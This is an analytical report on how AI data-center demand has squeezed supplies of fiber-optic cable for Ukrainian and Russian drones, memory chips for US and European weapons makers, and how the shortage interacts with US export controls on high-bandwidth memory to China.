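Ukraine began to catch up in mid-2025, and within months it had approved more than 80 designs of its own. Its Defense Procurement Agency supplied 374,000 fiber-guided drones that year. Denys Shmyhal, a former defense minister, gave a figure of 352,000 for July 2025 to January 2026, so the agency probably delivered nearly all of its 2025 total in the second half of the year. Still, Ukrainska Pravda reported in January 2026 that fiber-guided models made up no more than 15% of drones along the front. An officer in the National Guard's Khartiia unit said direct state supply met at most a third of what units needed.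 They got the rest through online marketplaces, from their own budgets or with soldiers' own money.

### What the fiber cost

According to the soldier Dimko Zhluktenko, the price of a 50 km spool rose from $300 to $2,500. Most Ukrainian units use shorter spools, but these need the same fiber. Yevhen Sukhynin, the founder of Ptashka Drones, had a contract at about $5 per km when his supplier asked for roughly $20 more, according to OSINTukraine (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations* reports that a representative of BlueBird Tech, another Ukrainian drone company, described a tenfold increase in November 2026.

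Chinese sellers were asking Russian customers for similar prices. For Nordsint's *Gone Fishing* (2026), an investigator posed as a buyer for the Russian military. Five sellers quoted between about $28 and $34.50 per km. One, a trader, said the price had been $13 before the Lunar New Year holiday in February, and that he had lost five clients in a month because of the increase. He offered a price valid for one hour, then found that somebody had already bought the fiber.

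Drone makers with fixed-price contracts absorbed the increase first. A company that had budgeted $5 per kilometer for fiber and had to pay $25 spent an extra $400 on every drone with a 20 km spool. Militarnyi reports that makers in both countries filled contracts at a loss. Ukraine's defense ministry responded by letting contract prices follow the cost of fiber and reels. *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that the agency signed the first amended contracts at the end of March. The change kept factories working but moved the extra cost to the state.

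Tech Trenches' *Silicon Valley Eats the War* reports that a drone's cost roughly doubled and that the fiber spool came to account for most of it. That fits the rise in fiber prices. If the other parts cost $500 and fiber rose from $4 to $34 per km, a drone with 20 km of fiber would go from $580 to $1,180, and fiber would make up 58% of the new total.

### Fiber or a satellite terminal

In March 2026, Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Vyryi Drone, said long spools of fiber no longer made sense to him because a satellite terminal cost less. At $20 per km, 35 km of fiber cost $700, or about 30,000 hryvnias. A terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, cost about 18,000 hryvnias, or $420 at the same exchange rate. At that fiber price, the terminal is cheaper than any spool longer than 21 km.

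| Fiber price per km | When | Fiber for 20 km | Fiber for 50 km | Starlink is cheaper beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Before 2026 | $100 | $250 | 84 km |
| $13 | Before the February holiday | $260 | $650 | 32 km |
| $20 | March 2026, Babenko's example | $400 | $1,000 | 21 km |
| $34 | April 2026 | $680 | $1,700 | 12 km |
| $50 | May 2026, wound and delivered | $1,000 | $2,500 | 8 km |

At the old price, fiber was cheaper than a Starlink terminal at any distance a fiber-guided drone could fly. By March, the break-even distance had fallen to the middle of the 15–25 km range that most Ukrainian units cover. Except in the last row, the table leaves out the cost of winding the fiber, so the comparison slightly favors fiber. A terminal on a bomber that returns can also be reused, while fiber rarely is. A satellite link also lets the pilot work far from the front, or, as Babenko put it, from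 a café in Kyiv.

A Starlink terminal needs a clear view of the sky, so it is a poor choice for flying into a shelter or under trees. It also depends on one company. In February 2026 Starlink disabled thousands of terminals that Russia had smuggled or stolen, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. Since then the cheaper option at long range has been available mainly to Ukraine. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) lists dependence on a single provider, and the possibility that it will block service in certain areas, among the weaknesses of Ukraine's communications.

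### Other ways to use less fiber

Radio relays are the main alternative to Starlink. In a mesh network, each drone passes on signals for the others, so an enemy has to jam many of them to break the connection. Russia turned to mesh radio for its long-range attack drones, which fly too far for fiber, and sped up the change after the Starlink shutdown. Ukraine also uses relays. *Ukraine deploys homemade 'flying modems' in daring drone attack* (Haslam, 2026) describes an attack on the Crimean Bridge in which airborne relays kept the video feed going despite Russian jamming.

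Russia still depends on Chinese suppliers when it uses relays. Its drones use modems from the Shenzhen company Xingkai. A Xingkai representative told Nordsint that the company had many Russian customers and suggested shipping some parts through Kyrgyzstan or Turkey. The Institute for the Study of War reported in October 2025 that Russian developers had made fiber-guided drones that relay signals to other drones, extending their reach to as much as 60 km.

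With partial autonomy, the pilot flies by radio, picks a target and lets software guide the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is strongest. Kostiuk and colleagues found that most artificial intelligence at the front does narrow jobs, such as tracking a target or correcting a route, while people keep control of lethal decisions. The pilot still needs a working link to find the target, so autonomy replaces fiber best where jamming covers only the end of the flight. The technology also supplements fiber. A Chinese seller offered Nordsint modules for tracking targets in the same deal as 500 spools of fiber.

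The simplest way to save money would be to use shorter spools. At $34 per km, cutting a spool from 20 km to 10 km saves $340, but the crew has to move 10 km closer to the enemy. There is little sign that either army has made that choice. Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026) quotes Ukrainian drone operator Serhii Lavrentiev as saying in May that Russian spools in the oblast had grown from 20–30 km in 2025 to 50 km.

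Ukraine can also wind more spools at home, but this saves only a small part of the price because it still has to import the fiber. Its parliament approved tax and customs incentives for cable makers in June 2025, according to DroneXL. One Chinese seller charged $29.84 per km for fiber plus $8.73 for processing, so winding in Ukraine could save at most 23%, before paying Ukrainian workers. Ukrainian firms mostly use homemade winding machines, and a momentary power cut can spoil a batch. At least one drone maker has begun buying fiber from India, according to Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025), though Indian suppliers are also short of materials.

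Pooling fiber orders is difficult. Ukraine plans to make about 70% of its state drone purchases in 2026 through an online system in which military units order directly from manufacturers. That may improve the drones, since units can avoid bad manufacturers, but each manufacturer still buys its own fiber. A single large order would not have helped much in early 2026 either. When Nordsint asked the Chinese manufacturer Hongan for 25,000 km, the company doubted that it could make so much, because its production was booked until the end of August. Ukraine would probably need a contract like the hyperscalers', signed before the shortage and backed by a deposit.

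### Which side lost more

Russia had several advantages as a buyer. It orders spools from China already wound and adapts its drones to fit them, which gives it steadier quality. Ukraine's purchases are split among hundreds of companies and middlemen, according to a summary by Vesti, a Russian state outlet, of a November 2026 *Financial Times* article. Rapid growth in the number of manufacturers may partly explain this. Annual registrations of new aircraft manufacturers in Ukraine, including drone makers, rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. 15min's *Rusija masiškai superka kinišką šviesolaidį dronams ir stumia iš rinkos Ukrainą*, a Lithuanian report, describes Russia as buying Chinese fiber in bulk and pushing Ukraine out of the market.

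Russian buying may be less centralized than it looks. Nordsint found that the largest importer of fiber-optic cable to Russia in 2025 was an individual entrepreneur.

Trade figures exaggerate the gap between Russia's and Ukraine's fiber supplies. In August 2025 China recorded exports of 527,865 km of fiber-optic cable to Russia and only 116 km to Ukraine. But Ukraine was receiving more than 50,000 fiber-guided drones a month at about that time. At 15 km each, they would need at least 750,000 km of fiber, almost all of which must have come through other countries or under other labels. Russian records are unreliable too. One company that offered fiber to Nordsint had shipped more than $10 million of goods to Russia in early 2025 and declared them as bicycles and bicycle parts.

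Evidence from the front suggests that the price did not hurt Russia more than Ukraine, because Russia's use of these drones does not seem to have fallen more. Lavrentiev said in May that 90% of the drones Russia used for attacks in his area were fiber-guided. Tatarigami, who founded the Ukrainian analysis group Frontelligence Insight, puts the share at 60% of FPV drones in certain key sectors and the total at 10,000 FPV drones a day. These are Ukrainian estimates for areas of heavy fighting, so the average along the front may be lower. The shares could also rise even if Russia were flying fewer drones.

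Ukraine's use of fiber-guided drones did not collapse either. By late April, its procurement agency had delivered about 344,000 of them in less than four months, a monthly rate about three times the 2025 average, though most probably came from contracts and fiber that predated the worst prices. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) provides better evidence. It reported in September that fiber-guided models made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Zhluktenko had said in May that fiber-guided drones were still flying, "although not as much as it used to be", and DroneXL concluded that the price was driving Ukraine to give up its own answer to jamming. But Zhluktenko's unit had more reason than most to cut back, because it was buying 50 km spools, for which Starlink had become a much cheaper alternative.

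If Russia flies 6,000 fiber-guided drones a day with 20 km of fiber each, it uses about 44 million km a year, and a price increase of $25 per km adds roughly $1.1 billion to its costs. At the pace of early 2026 and with 15–20 km per drone, Ukraine's state deliveries would use 17–22 million km a year and cost roughly $420–560 million more. Russia probably pays more in total, but Ukraine seems to have lost more for its size, because it has a smaller budget, spends more time looking for fiber and gets worse spools. Starlink made up for some of Ukraine's loss, at least on long flights.

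### Price or tactics

Several changes that look like responses to expensive fiber began before the price jumped. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, the race to add artificial intelligence to drones began in 2025, because of jamming. Russia adopted mesh radio for drones that could not have used fiber, and hurried because it had lost access to Starlink. Soldiers were also getting better at stopping fiber-guided drones. They shot at the drones, hung nets over roads and, from September 2025, tested a 150-meter fence of spinning barbed wire meant to catch and cut the fiber on the ground.

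The price of fiber mattered most where a substitute worked nearly as well. Suppose a drone's other parts cost $500, the target is 20 km away, and a fiber-guided drone hits it half the time. The hit rates in the table are illustrative.

| Drone | Cost per drone | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, moderate jamming | $500 | 20% | $2,500 |
| Radio, heavy jamming | $500 | 10% | $5,000 |
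| Fiber at $4 per km | $580 | 50% | $1,160 |
| Fiber at $34 per km | $1,180 | 50% | $2,360 |
| Fiber at $50 per km | $1,500 | 50% | $3,000 |

Under moderate jamming, the price increase eliminates most of fiber's advantage at $34 and all of it at $50. Under heavy jamming, fiber still has a large advantage. This could explain why units in the most heavily jammed sectors kept using fiber while others looked for alternatives.

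Although the armies' use grew, they might have bought far more at the old price. With a constant demand elasticity of 0.4, the figure used in earlier examples, a sixfold price increase would halve purchases. If Ukraine's purchases still tripled, its demand at the old price would have had to grow sixfold. The armies' real elasticity is unknown but probably lower, because commanders facing heavy jamming have few alternatives.

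The armies' own demand also raised the price. The *Financial Times* article, as summarized by Vesti, estimates that drone makers' demand could reach 146 million km of fiber by the end of 2026, 155% more than a year earlier. That implies about 57 million km in 2025, which matches earlier estimates for Russia and Ukraine together. Switching from 25 km spools to 50 km ones would account for most of the growth even if the number of drones stayed the same. If the forecast is right, data centers account for only about a third of the growth in combined demand from data centers and drone makers since 2024. Splitting the price increase roughly in that proportion, data centers would have added about $400 million a year to Russia's fiber bill and $140–190 million to Ukraine's.

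## Defense procurement in the United States and Europe

Ukrainian drone makers learned of the fiber shortage as soon as their suppliers sent new price quotes. A missile contains thousands of parts that pass through several layers of suppliers, so the company that assembles it may learn of a chip shortage only when a circuit board arrives late. Defense companies say data centers are already making their work harder. They are probably partly right, but the best-documented delays and cost increases have other causes.

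### What the industry says

On November 27, 2026, the Financial Times reported that the AI building boom had made it harder for American aerospace and defense companies to find workers and manufacturing resources, according to a summary in Kommersant, *FT узнала о нехватке ресурсов у оборонного сектора США из-за дата-центров* (2026). Eric Fanning, head of the Aerospace Industries Association, the sector's American trade group, told the newspaper that his industry has little influence over suppliers because it buys far less than carmakers, data centers or makers of consumer electronics. He said AI had made memory chips more expensive, and that advanced chip production had taken capacity from the older chips his industry uses. A representative of BRPH, an engineering and construction firm, said data center builders were also crowding defense companies out of the market for contractors, steel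 and factory equipment.

Both men have a stake in the argument, because the Pentagon is pressing the industry to deliver faster. But Fanning is clearly right about prices, since conventional DRAM costs more than five times as much as in mid-2025. He is only partly right about older chips. Chinese competition gave Samsung and Micron another reason to drop DDR4, and Micron's Virginia factory now makes an older type of DRAM for defense and other customers.

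### Small orders for old parts

The defense sector's revenue came close to $1 trillion in 2025, but its memory orders are tiny. A company that builds 2,000 missiles a year, with 20 memory chips in each, would need 80 wafers a year at 500 chips per wafer. A factory that processes 100,000 wafers a month handles that many about every 35 minutes, so no memory maker will change its plans to win that customer.

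By the same arithmetic, a memory maker could supply the missile company without noticeable loss to anyone else. The company's supply depends on whether a factory still makes the right chip and whether the order gets a place in the production queue.

Weapons take so long to develop that they end up needing old chips. A letter from Warren, Blumenthal and other Democratic members of Congress quotes a Government Accountability Office finding that major programs now expect to take almost 12 years to deliver even an initial capability, 18 months longer than before. By then the chipmaker may have moved on to a newer product. Engineers can't simply swap in the new chip, because DDR5, for example, needs a different circuit board from DDR4 and a compatible processor. The weapon's manufacturer then has to repeat its heat and vibration tests and check the software again.

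Under a fixed-price contract, the manufacturer pays for any increase in the cost of parts. If a $4 million missile contains $1,000 of memory, a fivefold increase in memory prices adds $4,000, or 0.1% of the missile's price. The same increase adds $800 to a $5,000 radio that contains $200 of memory, which is 16% of the radio's price and probably more than the whole profit. Small makers of cheap electronics are therefore much more exposed to memory prices than missile makers, whose main worry is getting the chips at all.

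### What a priority rating does

American weapons makers have an advantage that phone makers and carmakers lack, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to fill defense orders before others. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), which sets the rules, and explains them in a 2024 guide of the same name.

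An authorized buyer rates an order DO or DX. Suppliers must put DO orders ahead of unrated ones, and DX orders ahead of both. If a missile maker sends a DO-rated order for DRAM to Micron's factory in Virginia, Micron generally has to accept it, even from a new customer, and must reply within 15 working days, or 10 for a DX order. If Micron can't meet the delivery date, it has to offer the earliest date it can. Micron must fill the rated order before a conflicting unrated one from a cloud company, even if the cloud company has a long-term agreement or Micron has to divert chips that are ready to ship. The cloud company can't claim damages for the resulting delay.

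The missile maker must also rate its own orders to American suppliers for parts it needs to fill the contract. It can leave an order of less than $125,000 unrated if the parts will arrive in time anyway. Many chip orders from weapons makers may fall below that limit, so a supplier might not know that an order is for a weapon until somebody notices that the order is late.

Ratings do little to control prices. A supplier must not give a rated order worse terms than a comparable unrated one, but BIS states that the system isn't meant to secure a price advantage. The supplier can also pass on the extra costs of meeting the delivery date. The original 1950 act let the government set price ceilings, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense explains.

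A rating has no legal force abroad, even over the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. This is a serious gap because most DRAM comes from Asia. The Pentagon can ask for help in 17 countries with which it has supply arrangements, including South Korea and Japan, and Canada has a separate procedure. The 2024 guide's list of these countries does not include Taiwan, the home of Nanya and Winbond, which make older kinds of DRAM.

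The government also can't force a company to make something it no longer supplies. A rating would move a DDR4 order to the front of the queue at a factory that makes DDR4, but it couldn't restart a closed production line. A rating also doesn't help much when every buyer has one. Suppliers fill conflicting orders with the same rating by required delivery date and then by the date received, so two missile programs with DO ratings still compete for the same part.

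A company can use the priority rating on a weapons contract to buy parts, repair supplies and materials, but it generally needs separate authority to use the rating to buy production equipment or expand a plant. Without that authority, a missile maker that wants a transformer for a new factory waits in the same queue as a data center builder. At the average wait of 128 weeks reported by Wood Mackenzie, a power transformer ordered in August 2026 would arrive in early 2029.

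The system also depends on a law that Congress must keep renewing. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times, but most of it lapsed in October 2025. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, the loss of rating authority probably had the widest effect on contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) reports that Congress restored the act that November until January 2026. Congress has since extended it twice, most recently to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would add five years but could also limit when a president may use ratings.

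### Stocks and prepayment

A weapons maker can also protect itself by buying early. If a program uses 40,000 memory chips a year and expects to run for ten years, it needs 400,000. They would cost $2 million at $5 each and $10 million at five times that price, both small sums for a missile program. Deciding who pays is harder, because a contractor with orders for one year takes a risk by buying parts for ten.

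Under the priority system, a company that fills a rated order from its own stock can place another rated order within 90 days to replace the parts it used. It can't use rated orders to build up stock in advance.

Hyperscalers secure supply by committing to five years of purchases and paying deposits. The closest military equivalent is a multiyear contract that lets the manufacturer buy several years' worth of parts at once. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap budget law signed in September 2026 blocks new contracts of this kind unless Congress later provides the money. The restriction came at a bad time because AI companies were reserving memory for 2028.

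### Named programs and their problems

There seems to be no public case of a named American or European weapons program running late mainly because of AI demand. The table lists some of the cost increases and delays that companies and governments have reported. The sources are *Defense startups raid auto and fracking sectors for parts to speed weapons* (Stone, 2026), Stone and Jain, *Defense Sector Inflation Threatens to Eat Away at Budget Plus-Ups* (Magnuson, 2026), and GovConWire.

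| Program | Reported problem | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles from Lockheed Martin, Boeing and RTX | Production held back | Shortage of solid rocket motors |
| Lockheed's older fixed-price contracts | Lower profit in early 2026 | Inflation, tariffs, prices agreed years ago |
| Switzerland's order for 36 F-35A fighters | Switzerland will buy fewer | Energy and material costs |
| Columbia-class submarines, 2021 program | Up to $566.5 million of extra cost | None given |
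| Virginia-class submarines, 2019 program | Up to $561.1 million of extra cost | None given |

AI could have added a little to several of these increases, since data centers buy steel and copper and compete for electricians. But the submarine programs date from before AI companies' orders were large. Ordinary artillery shells contain no memory chips, yet Magnuson reports that the 155mm shells Ukraine fires cost about $8,000 each in early 2026, well above the price before the war. Defense manufacturing costs could clearly rise a lot without demand from data centers.

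The surge in munitions use has affected missile supply much more than AI data centers have. In the first month of the war with Iran, American forces fired over 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles and more than 1,000 Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. CSIS estimates in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon presses defense firms to build weapons as Iran war depletes stocks* put the world's stock of Patriot missiles at fewer than 827 in the summer of 2026, down from 2,200 before the war, and THAAD stocks at fewer than 278, down from 452. Fortune (2026) reported that American forces might have to fire fewer interceptors at incoming Iranian weapons, which would raise the chance of one getting through.

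Rocket motors were a bottleneck before memory prices surged. Since 2022 the United States has used more than 50,000 rockets, missiles and other munitions that need them, according to Stone. Data centers don't buy rocket motors, but a missile needs both a motor and chips. If a factory can get motors for 600 missiles and chips for 900, it builds 600. If it loses a fifth of the chips to AI, it still has enough for 720 and output stays at 600, but if it loses half, it has enough for only 450 and output falls by a quarter. AI's effect on missile output could therefore go unnoticed for years and then appear suddenly, perhaps just after new motor factories open.

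Money has also limited weapons production, and more chips would not have removed that limit. In August 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave companies 21 days to propose faster deliveries and new factories. The Pentagon had announced several agreements to buy more weapons, but most depend on funds that Congress has not approved. Tom Karako of CSIS said that "almost nothing has been contracted". One exception is a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for Lockheed to triple its production of the PAC-3, the newest Patriot interceptor, by 2030. The stopgap law also bars the Pentagon from raising production above what its 2026 funds can sustain until December 11.

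RTX made 20% more of several key munitions in 2025, including the AMRAAM air-to-air missile, and planned another significant increase in 2026, according to Defense One (2026). This is evidence that a lack of chips wasn't holding those programs back in 2025, but most of the rise in memory prices came later.

The companies' answers to Feinberg would be better evidence than any of this, since he asked them to name the factories and investments they need. The Pentagon had not disclosed those answers as of September 21, according to Oliverio (2026), *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*. If the companies name electrical equipment or builders as the main obstacle, BRPH's complaint will look more important than Fanning's. BRPH's complaint already seems stronger for the next few years, because the Pentagon wants new factories while data center builders are buying the electrical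 equipment those factories need. There is a similar overlap in jet engines, since four Western companies make most of the castings for both jet engines and power turbines, according to Business Report's *AI boom spins up demand for turbine makers*.

### Car chips and fracking pipe

Newer companies are trying to avoid specialized military parts. Stone describes startups that use automotive chips and pipe made for fracking, and that copy production methods from drugmakers. The startups mainly want to make missiles faster and more cheaply, so the AI boom is at most one reason for the change.

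Automotive chips are a sensible choice for a missile startup because carmakers also need parts that survive heat and vibration, and they buy them in large numbers for years. A startup that uses the same chips benefits from that demand. It is still exposed to the memory shortage, because memory for cars has also become much more expensive and some car suppliers have reserved theirs in advance. A startup without a contract may have to wait behind carmakers.

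Established manufacturers can redesign their circuit boards around chips that factories still make. This is worth doing for a weapon with many years of production ahead, but a final bulk purchase of the old chip is usually cheaper for one whose production is nearly finished. Retesting takes the most time in a redesign, and in June 2026 the trade groups that wrote to the Trump administration asked for faster approval of redesigned products.

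A $3 billion U.S. program from 2024 pays for secure production of advanced chips for the military (Albon 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*), but it does little for weapons that need older types of memory. In July 2026, President Trump authorized the Pentagon to use AI to map weaknesses in its supply chains (DefenseScoop, *Trump authorizes use of AI for defense supply chain mapping*). This could help because nobody can rate or stockpile a part without knowing which weapons need it.

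Suppliers get uneven relief when their costs rise. Some federal contracts contain clauses that adjust the price when costs change, and in December 2022 Congress temporarily allowed the Pentagon to raise prices on existing contracts because of inflation. The stopgap law lets the Navy cover cost increases on 20 shipbuilding programs. A small electronics company with a fixed-price contract is much less likely to get such help from Congress. Ukraine's defense ministry has done more to protect its suppliers from rising costs by letting drone prices follow the cost of fiber.

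Chinese memory is another possible source of relief. Apple, Dell and HP are considering chips from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Akhter (2026) argues in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* that using these chips, even only in products sold in China, would help a state-backed company become a global competitor. Akhter wants Washington to add CXMT to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. A bipartisan group of lawmakers asked for the same in July. American weapons makers could hardly use CXMT's chips, but they might benefit if Apple did, because Apple would then buy less from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

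Akhter, a Microsoft lawyer writing in a personal capacity, accepts that the policy would keep a cheap supplier out of the Western market in the near term, but defends it as a way to limit dependence on China later. Weapons need so few chips that protecting defense orders directly would probably cost less than opening the market to CXMT.

### Europe's dependence on foreign chips

European governments are spending more on weapons, but Europe can't make enough chips for them. Wu (2026), in *Europe's defense boom has a semiconductor problem*, describes this as a structural bottleneck for missiles, drones, radar and electronic warfare. The problem is especially clear in memory. Qimonda, Europe's last large DRAM maker, went bankrupt in 2009, and none of the three companies that now dominate the DRAM market is European.

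Priority rules are less useful to Europe than to the United States. The European Union's 2023 Chips Act allows the European Commission to put certain orders first at some chip plants during a declared crisis, but the Commission can't use this power to get memory that those plants don't make. A European weapons maker can ask for an American priority rating on an order to a US supplier. The US Bureau of Industry and Security decides each request individually, and approves it only if it judges that the purchase serves American national defense.

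Supply arrangements with the Pentagon also vary among European countries. The 2024 list includes Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, but not France, one of Europe's largest arms producers. These arrangements depend on cooperation that could weaken in a severe shortage. If Washington adopted Senator Moreno's proposal to restrict memory exports, European weapons makers would have to get more of their chips from Asia, where they have no priority.

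Except for the fiber in Ukraine's drones, there is even less evidence in Europe than in the United States that AI demand has delayed a particular weapon. Switzerland's decision to buy fewer F-35s is the clearest European case of rising costs reducing an order. Swiss officials attributed the reduction to their spending limit.

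## Whether scarcity helps governments control AI hardware

Samsung and SK Hynix don't have to fill a European weapons maker's order first, but the US government can stop them from selling their most advanced memory to China. This is an example of compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the hardware it runs on. It works best at a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny the product to others. Being cut off should hurt a buyer more during a shortage, because other suppliers have no chips to spare. But a shortage also raises the reward for smuggling chips or learning to make them, and it can leave the important decisions to chipmakers instead of governments.

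### Why governments look to hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the main early case for governing AI by controlling its hardware. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but chips are physical objects that a seller can count and refuse to deliver. Large AI projects need thousands of them, in buildings that use a lot of power and are hard to hide. There are also few suppliers, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The controls could be narrow, because AI chips for data centers made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

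With that control, governments could track who is building large AI systems, for example through a chip registry. They could steer chips toward defensive or public uses and cut off developers who break safety rules. Sastry and colleagues warned that buyers would smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and that China would have a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement.

The argument that governments can control AI hardware depends more on concentration among suppliers than on scarcity. ASML would be a chokepoint even if it had machines to spare, because a country it refused to supply would need many years to build its own. Copper can be scarce without being a chokepoint, because many countries mine it.

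Since 2024 the United States has mostly used its control over AI hardware to deny chips to China and has done less to monitor AI development at home. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for reports on very large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

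The rule that replaced it covers data centers outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to such a data center if it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned users.

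### The ban on selling HBM to China

High-bandwidth memory is the best test of whether scarcity helps governments control AI hardware, because it is scarce and tightly controlled. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), first restricted it in December 2024. The controls also apply to chips made abroad with American technology, so they cover the two South Korean suppliers.

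The rule covers memory that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of its area, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. A stack of HBM3E transfers about 1,200 gigabytes per second from about 121 square millimeters, or roughly 10 per square millimeter, which is about five times the limit. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets American and allied companies ship some older memory, below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, under certain conditions. Otherwise an exporter needs a license, which the government presumes it will refuse for a Chinese company, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

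The ban was still in force in late 2026. The November rule on data centers adds no restrictions on HBM but leaves the older ones in place. A related rule would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. The government has suspended it until January 10, 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, increased production at first despite the ban. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. But Huawei was using up stockpiles. Forkast reports that Huawei had obtained about 13 million HBM stacks. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, or two years of production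 at the projected 2025 rate.

Memory then became the main limit on Huawei's production of AI chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis forecast that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have enough capacity to make the processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled HBM and slower substitutes. With only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. So perhaps three-quarters of Huawei's 2026 output depends on memory that the ban is meant to keep out, or on substitutes for it.

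Comparisons with Nvidia can make Huawei look weaker than it is. Nvidia is also growing quickly, so Huawei's share could fall while its output rises. According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its AI chip production, and Bloomberg's economists saw the plan as real progress in working around the controls.

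Estimates of China's own HBM production are also uncertain. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives a best guess of 7 million "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 AI chips. These figures agree only if the 7 million are finished stacks. If they are single memory chips that go into stacks of eight, they would supply fewer than 80,000 AI chips.

Even the lower figure may be optimistic. As of late November 2026, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has started making small quantities of HBM3E, but only 20–30% of that output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix (EconoTimes, *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments*, 2026).

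### What the shortage adds to the ban

When chips are plentiful, a manufacturer loses money by refusing a customer. In 2023, when Micron was losing billions of dollars, a ban on selling to a large buyer would have hurt the company. Today Samsung can sell any HBM stack it can't sell to Huawei to someone else. When the ban began, The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* predicted that Nvidia, AMD and other chip designers would benefit from the extra supply. The ban therefore costs manufacturers little during the shortage, so they have less reason to lobby against it.

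Huawei also cannot buy HBM elsewhere. Kuo (2026) reports in *Weekly news roundup* that by February 2026 Micron had sold all its HBM through the end of the year and could meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from some key customers. Even a small new supplier outside the reach of American rules would probably have committed its output already.

The ban probably accounts for most of the gap in Huawei's HBM supply, although the shortage may have held Huawei back even without it. A company that wanted to buy HBM in 2026 would have been competing with the hyperscalers for chips that were already under contract. Without the ban, though, Huawei could have signed its own long-term agreement in 2024 or 2025, as American companies did, and would probably have paid whatever price was necessary.

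Scarcity also makes it easier for governments to attach conditions to exports. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed license applications to export some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. The conditions include testing by an independent laboratory and a cap on shipments. Chinese companies have a reason to accept them because the H200 is much better than their alternatives. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, which is similar to the H200 (cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*).

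The government can also weaken its own chokepoint by approving H200 exports to China. The H200 contains HBM3E, which an exporter could not send to China separately, so each approved H200 gives a Chinese buyer the memory that Huawei lacks, along with a better processor.

### How the shortage undermines the ban

High prices have made smuggling more profitable. According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), a broker in Shenzhen told the technology publication The Information that an HBM3E stack cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own memory. TechRadar noted that the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no quantities, so the scale of the trade is unknown.

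A smuggler who buys stacks for $500 each and sells them for $700 loses money if more than 29% are seized by customs or lost in accidents. At a sale price of $4,000, the smuggler can lose 87% and still break even. Enforcement that would have ended the business in 2025 might therefore barely slow it now.

But the price is also evidence that the ban works. If smuggling were easy, competition among smugglers would have brought the Chinese price close to the price elsewhere. At the broker's price, the memory for an AI chip with eight stacks would cost $32,000, and few customers could afford many such chips. Part of the increase in the smuggled price comes from the general shortage. Ordinary DRAM contract prices rose nearly fourfold between late 2025 and late 2026, while the smuggled price rose perhaps six to thirteenfold, depending on what "several hundred" dollars means.

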